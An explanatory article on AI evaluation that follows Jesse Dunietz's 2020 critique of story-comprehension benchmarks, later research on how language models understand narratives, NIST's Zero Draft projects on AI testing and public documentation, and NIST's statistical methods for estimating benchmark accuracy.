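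Dunietz and his coauthors acknowledged the limits of multiple choice. Real questions rarely come with a list of answers, and choosing an answer is easier than producing one. Programs can also exploit accidental clues in the wording, sometimes without seeing the passage. The researchers therefore found XLNet's failure more telling, since the format should have helped it. They did not consider multiple choice an adequate way to demonstrate comprehension in the long run.

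Free answers would be more convincing but are hard to score. The automatic measures of the time, such as BLEU and ROUGE, mostly counted shared words, so they could reward a wrong answer that sounded right. Human judges could check each answer against a scoring guide, or ask about the same fact in several ways, but they are expensive and don't always agree. Dunietz and his coauthors also suggested having judges compare two systems' answers side by side, which makes omissions easier to spot, but they said they had not solved the problem.

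### The magazine essay

Later that year, Dunietz made a bolder argument in an MIT Technology Review essay. It centred on the "world model", a representation of the people, places, events and relationships in a text that a reader can use to fill in gaps or imagine what would have happened otherwise. Dunietz wrote that if systems need faithful world models, evaluations should test for them systematically. He credited the four-part template to Ferrucci.

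He also applied the criticism to newer systems. He wrote that researchers could usually stump a leading reading system within a few tries, and that questions about its world model could leave even GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, "babbling about cycloptic blades of grass". This is an anecdote, and the paper's experiment didn't include GPT-3.

The essay ended with a call for investment in measurement, which Dunietz suspected would advance the field at least as much as "the next gargantuan model". As a forecast about building better systems, this has held up poorly, because much larger models later improved at story questions without any widely adopted template for what developers should test.

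### Story comprehension since then

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the pilot on a newer model. A newer model could also score high because the answers leaked into its training data, since the stories and questions have been public for years. Other tests leave little doubt that models have improved enormously.

In March 2024, Shultz, Wise and Nobandegani gave GPT-4 eight yes/no questions on each of 11 short stories, and they reported the results in *Text Understanding in GPT-4 vs Humans*. The test was designed to assess people with brain damage, and its publishers keep the material private. GPT-4 scored 97 percent, against 93 percent for 40 adults without brain damage. It gave no definite answer to six questions, and without the half marks it received for those, it also scored 93 percent. Half the questions were about things the stories only implied, and on those GPT-4 scored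 93 percent, against 90.5 for the adults. This is strong evidence against the idea that language models can't make such inferences. But the test is still an exam for humans, with the gaps that Dunietz and colleagues complained of.

Longer and subtler material was harder for the models tested in two 2025 papers, though those models are now old. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja found that leading models of the time struggled to detect plot holes, especially in longer stories. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* tested GPT-4o and several open models on how verb forms present events as finished or ongoing. The models mostly agreed with people in typical cases but differed sharply from them in unusual ones.

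More recent results are better but still uneven. In *FocalLens* (2026), models labelled the point of view in two works of fiction almost perfectly but were weaker on focalization, or whose perceptions and attitudes shape the narration. Retrieval, the step that finds relevant passages for the model, can also limit a score. In *Narrative World Model* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 answered 90 percent of 176 multi-step questions about stories with one retrieval method and 57 percent with another. On a general test of reasoning over long documents, *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) lists scores of 88.7 percent for Kimi K3 and 85.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.1. Those documents aren't necessarily stories, but given such scores, a leading model would be very unlikely to struggle with Mr. Green today.

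The 2020 finding about existing systems is therefore out of date, but the argument about test design still holds, because a model can do well on a test that leaves out most of what matters. *NarraBench* (2025) starts from a taxonomy of what understanding a narrative involves and finds that existing benchmarks cover about 27 percent of it. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey of 68 papers, lists modelling narrative time, one of the template's four parts, among the problems that remain largely unaddressed. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) still uses Cosmos QA, one of the datasets that Dunietz and colleagues criticised, to test inference about stories.

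### The same problem in 2025

By 2025 researchers were making related arguments about AI evaluation in general. Three of the main papers share authors, and Angelina Wang co-wrote all three, so they aren't fully independent support for those arguments.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, come closest to the 2020 paper's argument. They borrow a four-level scheme from political science that goes from a broad idea to an explicit definition, then to the instruments for measuring it, and finally to the measurements. They argue that AI researchers often jump from the broad idea to the instruments. For example, makers of mathematics benchmarks start from different notions of mathematical reasoning and rarely spell them out in full.

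The Elemental Cognition work fits this scheme. "Comprehension" is the broad idea, the template is the definition, the 201 questions are the instrument and 37 percent is a measurement. Wallach and colleagues also want people outside machine learning to help decide what a concept should include, whereas Dunietz and his colleagues relied mainly on cognitive science and their own view of likely applications. Wallach's group also wants researchers to check the finished instrument in several ways, such as comparing its results with those of other tests of the same concept. The only such check in the 2020 pilot was the two human scores.

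Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, put more weight on tracking how systems perform in real settings after they are in use, and they want institutions that can pay for such tests. Running one broad benchmark, HELM, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models alone, while older tests such as SQuAD could run on a laptop within hours.

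Their history of the thermometer also complicates the advice to start with a definition. Early thermometers disagreed with one another, and the effort to calibrate them led to a better understanding of temperature. A definition of comprehension may likewise need to change as people use it. Dunietz and colleagues would probably not object, since they called their template a first attempt and invited others to refine it.

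Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, disagree more directly that a good test must begin with a full definition. They start from the claim someone wants to make. A high score on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, is reasonable evidence that a model can answer more questions of that kind, but much weaker evidence of general reasoning. An imperfect test can therefore support a narrow claim, and so can many of the datasets that Dunietz and his colleagues found inadequate in 2020. SQuAD scores may be weak evidence of comprehension and still help someone choose a system for looking up facts in product manuals.

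The same standard applies to the template. Dunietz and colleagues recommended it because they expected systems that could answer its questions to be more useful, for example to a hospital searching its records for patients who stopped taking a drug because of side effects. To support that claim, someone would have to show that systems that score higher on the template's questions find more of the right patients. The 2020 pilot didn't test this.

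## Drafting standards for AI testing and documentation at NIST

The Zero Drafts project, which NIST announced in March 2025, is meant to make AI standards quicker to write and open to more kinds of experts. Speed matters because governance rules could fragment, and the technology could move on, before a standard appears. These aims conflict because a larger, more varied group usually takes longer to agree. NIST therefore collects opinions and writes a full draft for the standards committee before the formal process starts. In his 2026 slides, Dunietz calls this "pre-standardization" and treats it as an experiment that may or may not speed up the process.

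NIST first proposed four topics. It chose public documentation of AI datasets and models, and testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). It set aside synthetic content and a shared vocabulary for the parts of AI systems, though it may return to them. For each chosen topic, NIST publishes an outline, takes comments, writes a full draft and revises it after more comments. People can take part by sending an email or hosting a listening session, without joining a standards committee. The US Chamber of Commerce praised this approach in its comment on the TEVV outline, Richards (2025), *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*.

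NIST then submits the finished draft to INCITS/AI, the industry-led committee that represents the United States in the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. If INCITS/AI decides to propose the draft and the international committee accepts it, members can rewrite it through the usual consensus process, so the finished standard could differ a good deal from what NIST drafted. NIST doesn't expect to maintain either document itself, though it plans to contribute heavily to the documentation standard as one of many participants.

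### Four terms for checking an AI system

NIST's *Outline* (2025) for the TEVV standard has no named author, so its positions are the institution's. The document's main practical contribution so far is a set of definitions.

Evaluation is the broadest of the four terms. NIST defines it as using a clear and documented method to determine whether, or how far, something meets a documented set of criteria. For example, a hospital that wants software to flag signs of pneumonia on chest X-rays carries out an evaluation when it compares three vendors' products on accuracy, speed and privacy.

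Verification means evaluating whether a system meets its specification. For example, if a contract requires software to catch at least 90 percent of pneumonia cases on images from a standard X-ray machine, and the software catches 460 out of 500, or 92 percent, it passes.

Validation evaluates whether the system meets the needs of its intended use. The hospital's doctors may mostly use the software at night, on images from a portable machine. If it catches only 390 out of 500 cases under those conditions, or 78 percent, it may fail validation even though it passed verification. The vendor can verify the software from the contract alone, but validating it requires knowing who will use it and for what.

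Testing is one method of evaluation, which measures a defined characteristic by a strict, repeatable procedure. Running the software on 500 labelled images is a test, and so is sending it 200 images at once to see whether it slows down. Interviewing radiologists about whether the alerts help them isn't a test in this sense, but it can be part of an evaluation. The same test can be used for either verification or validation.

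Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, objected in its comment on the outline that evaluation is wider than TEVV. It listed benchmarking, safety evaluations, measurement of underlying abilities, exploratory testing and studies of real-world impact as separate approaches. Part of this disagreement is about words, because running a benchmark fits NIST's definition of testing and a study of impact can fit its definition of evaluation. Exploratory testing fits less well, since NIST's definition starts from documented criteria and someone probing a model for unexpected behaviour doesn't have criteria yet. A company that followed the definition literally could skip the work most likely to find such behaviour.

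Hugging Face also wanted the main text to cover contamination, when test questions leak into training data, and saturation, when models score so high that a benchmark can no longer distinguish them. NIST had mentioned contamination only in its plans for the appendices. Hugging Face reported that about 3 percent of benchmark questions can be retrieved from public sources and that performance falls by 15 percent without the leaked material. Three percent of the questions can change an overall score by at most three points, so the 15 percent drop presumably applies only to the affected questions.

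### What an evaluation can't settle

NIST acknowledges that AI evaluation has limits, partly because some goals are hard to measure. A hospital can count missed pneumonias, but it is much harder to measure whether doctors trust the software the right amount. NIST's own example is user satisfaction, which an organisation can break into small automated measures or leave abstract and ask about in a survey. The narrower measures tend to be more reliable, but they may be less valid because they leave out much of what satisfaction means. NIST expects that these evaluation methods may never fully apply to some disputed questions about ethical behaviour.

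Evaluation results can also become outdated, because the hospital may buy new X-ray machines or start treating older patients, and some AI systems keep learning after release. NIST wants evaluators to explain how long and under what conditions they expect their results to hold, and to repeat the evaluation where necessary.

With ordinary software, engineers can often test each part separately and then test how the parts fit together. This works less well for AI because a model's behaviour is hard to predict from its design or training data, and that behaviour affects everything built on the model. The people who understand the parts also work in different organisations. For example, a hospital knows how it will use a model but doesn't know the model itself, and the developer who trained it may not know about that use.

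Finally, many findings are only probabilistic. If software makes no serious mistakes on 300 randomly chosen cases, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be about 1 percent, because a system with that rate would make none in 300 cases about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out rarer mistakes takes many more cases, and the cases have to resemble those in actual use. NIST wants evaluators to state this uncertainty, what they couldn't measure, and why they chose their methods.

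### Why NIST prescribes no methods

NIST decided not to require particular methods because they are changing too quickly and some aren't mature enough to standardise. It also wants one framework that works for any sector and any type of AI. The main text would help an organisation set its objectives, turn them into measurable requirements and choose suitable methods. An appendix would list common methods, with their strengths and weaknesses.

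This is a sensible response to an unsettled field, but it means two companies could both follow the framework, choose different tests and produce results that nobody can compare. In its plan for AI standards, NIST prefers standards that state the result a system must achieve, whereas this one would mostly guide how to test the system.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a non-profit supported by companies that develop advanced AI, thought a single framework wasn't enough. In its comment, it also used the example of a pneumonia classifier, for which requirements are fairly easy to write because its inputs and outputs are narrow and people understand its risks. But nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model might do, which could include helping with a biological attack or a cyberattack. The Forum asked for an appendix of separate guidance for these models. It wanted evaluators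 to work with specialists such as virologists, and often to measure marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools.

The Forum has a good point about requirements. Verification needs a specification and validation needs a known use, and the developer of a general-purpose model has neither in full. The Forum's proposed solution is more debatable. It pointed NIST to its own technical reports for good practice, which would give developers a large say in how others judge their products. An appendix of current practices would also become outdated quickly, which is why NIST avoided prescribing methods.

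The Forum also wanted a clear distinction between a model and the system built around it, because developers usually add filters and other safeguards before release. A model that gives dangerous answers on its own may be part of a system that blocks them, and some risks appear only in a particular application. NIST had used both terms without defining them, though it warned that organisations checking only the security of their model would miss weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure.

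NIST doesn't appear to have published a full TEVV draft that responds to these comments. At the end of July 2026, its project page still had only the outline, and ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) described the documentation draft as the first document from the pilot.

In August 2026, NIST released a draft of related guidance, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals. NIST doesn't present it as the zero draft. The draft covers everything from simple statistical models to AI agents, so it keeps the single flexible framework that the Forum considered insufficient. NIST also asked for comments on the definitions of the same four terms, which suggests it still hadn't settled them a year after the outline.

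NIST's November 2026 draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, comes closer to meeting one of the Forum's requests. It concerns uplift, or how much AI improves what people can do ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term some NIST pages now use for AI). Measuring uplift, like measuring marginal risk, requires a comparison with what people can do without the AI. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

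### The documentation draft

The other zero draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), is further along. It proposes standard forms for describing datasets and models to the public. Amironesei and Dunietz want writers to concentrate on information that readers are likely to act on, for example when they decide whether a model suits their purpose. Dunietz and his colleagues made a similar argument about comprehension tests in 2020, when they proposed starting from what a system's users need.

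The dataset template has seven main fields and the model template has eight. Each template comes with a default "profile", a more detailed version with subfields and stricter expectations. Other groups can write their own profiles, for example for medical data, and can make the requirements for a field stricter but not looser.

| Field in the model template | Basic template | Default profile |
|---|---|---|
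| Identifying details | Required | Required |
| Intended use | Optional | Recommended |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional | Required if outsiders can use the model under specific terms, otherwise recommended |
| Design | Optional | Recommended |
| Training | Optional | Recommended |
| Evaluation | Optional | Recommended |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Recommended |
| Governance | Recommended | Recommended |

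"Required" here means that a developer can't truthfully claim to follow the standard without the item, not that the law demands it. A developer could therefore follow the basic template by identifying the model and reporting nothing about how well it works.

The default profile covers evaluation in much more detail. It recommends that developers describe their methods, say which are automated and which involve people, document the datasets they used, and report their measures and results. If they report results separately for several tasks, they must say which intended use each set of results concerns. This rule is useful because it makes it harder to present a good score on one task as evidence about another. Developers should also disclose any limitations that their evaluations reveal and users wouldn't otherwise notice.

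Other important details are optional, such as evaluations by outsiders, performance under attack or on unfamiliar data, and the reliability of the results, including confidence intervals. A developer could report a score of 85 percent without indicating its uncertainty and still conform.

The profile is stricter about datasets than about models. If a dataset has a defined use, its provider must describe how they assessed its quality and suitability, whereas evidence about a model's performance is only recommended. If others have publicly traced harm to a dataset or a similar one, its provider must include an analysis of the risks, but the same analysis is only recommended for models. The profile gives no reason for the difference. It also recommends describing a dataset's annotators and how the provider checked that they agreed, a subject Dunietz knows well from his doctoral research.

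Amironesei and Dunietz give several reasons for keeping the templates flexible. Detailed documents take time to write, are hard to keep up to date, and can overwhelm readers. Evaluation results may help attackers as well as customers, and details about training data can expose personal information or trade secrets. BSA (2025), a software industry group, had raised the last concern in its comment on an earlier outline, asking for different levels of disclosure and better protection of proprietary information. Amironesei and Dunietz now advise leaving such information out of public documents. An organisation that certifies compliance could still turn the recommendations into requirements.

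The strongest criticism came from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil society group, which objected that the 2025 outline covered only datasets and models, not whole AI systems. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, CDT argued that many of the most serious risks come from how components interact. CDT had found several research frameworks for documenting systems, and asked NIST to say that it would address system documentation later.

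The 2026 draft meets the last request but still doesn't cover systems. Amironesei and Dunietz define a model as only its architecture and parameters, which excludes even a filter that checks its answers before users see them. They considered including such filters but found no principled way to include some components and exclude others. They also judged that the literature on documenting entire systems was too thin to support a standard, so they disagree with CDT about how mature the research is. Their caution is understandable, but the public usually deals with complete systems. People could read accurate documentation of a chatbot's model and still learn little about how the chatbot behaves.

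CDT had more success with its other suggestions. It wanted "robustness" to cover both resistance to attack and consistent performance under different conditions, and the default profile now mentions both. The profile also separates datasets by their role in training or evaluation and includes a separate recommended field for governance. CDT also asked for disclosure of any overlap between training and test data, but none of the evaluation fields specifically mentions that overlap.

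### Measurement research by NIST colleagues

Developers can report an evaluation properly only if they know what it measured and how certain the result is. Other NIST staff are working on these questions, and Dunietz isn't an author of either publication below.

Keller, Steed and Bergman list open questions in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a blog post for CAISI, NIST's centre for testing advanced AI. One is how evaluators can establish construct validity, so that a claim about "mathematical reasoning" rests on more than accuracy on some mathematics problems. Others are how well tests before release predict what happens afterwards, and what human performance researchers should compare a model with. The list also includes how best to report evaluation results, so the documentation draft is an attempt to standardise something that colleagues at NIST still consider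 unsettled. This may be another reason to keep its requirements light.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) address uncertainty in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3). They distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the exact questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all similar questions.

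Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 benchmark questions correctly and gives the same answers every time. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80 percent. Its generalized accuracy, meaning its accuracy across all the questions of that kind someone could have asked, is uncertain because the 200 questions are only a sample. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or about 2.8 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 74.5 to 85.5 percent. One model can therefore be clearly better than another on a benchmark without being clearly better at that kind of question. The documentation draft has an optional field for confidence intervals, but no instruction to state whether the interval is for benchmark or generalized accuracy.

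The researchers tested 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. They analysed the results with generalized linear mixed models, which can estimate each language model's ability and each question's difficulty together. In the simplest version, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the language model's ability minus the question's difficulty. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, this method's estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simpler methods but had narrower confidence intervals. The added precision depends on further assumptions about the data, some of which evaluators can check.

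The method can also reveal differences that an average doesn't show. A group of the language models averaged about 83 percent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. "Penguins in a Table" has word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies" involves judging whether an argument is logically valid. For example, one model might always get the same 83 of 100 questions right and the other 17 wrong, while another might have an 83 percent chance of getting each question right on any attempt. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, the total variance for both models is 0.83 × 0.17, or about 0.14. All of that variance is between questions for the first model and between attempts at the same question for the second.

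The real results were less extreme, but the penguin task was closer to the first pattern and the logic task was closer to the second. Asking three times and taking the majority answer wouldn't help the first imaginary model. On valid-or-invalid questions like those in the logic task, it would raise the second model's accuracy to about 92 percent (0.83³ + 3 × 0.83² × 0.17) if the attempts were independent.

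The difficulty estimates can help evaluators spot questions that need another look, though none of this establishes that a benchmark measures the right thing. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. NIST suggests that people and models may struggle with different questions, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people.
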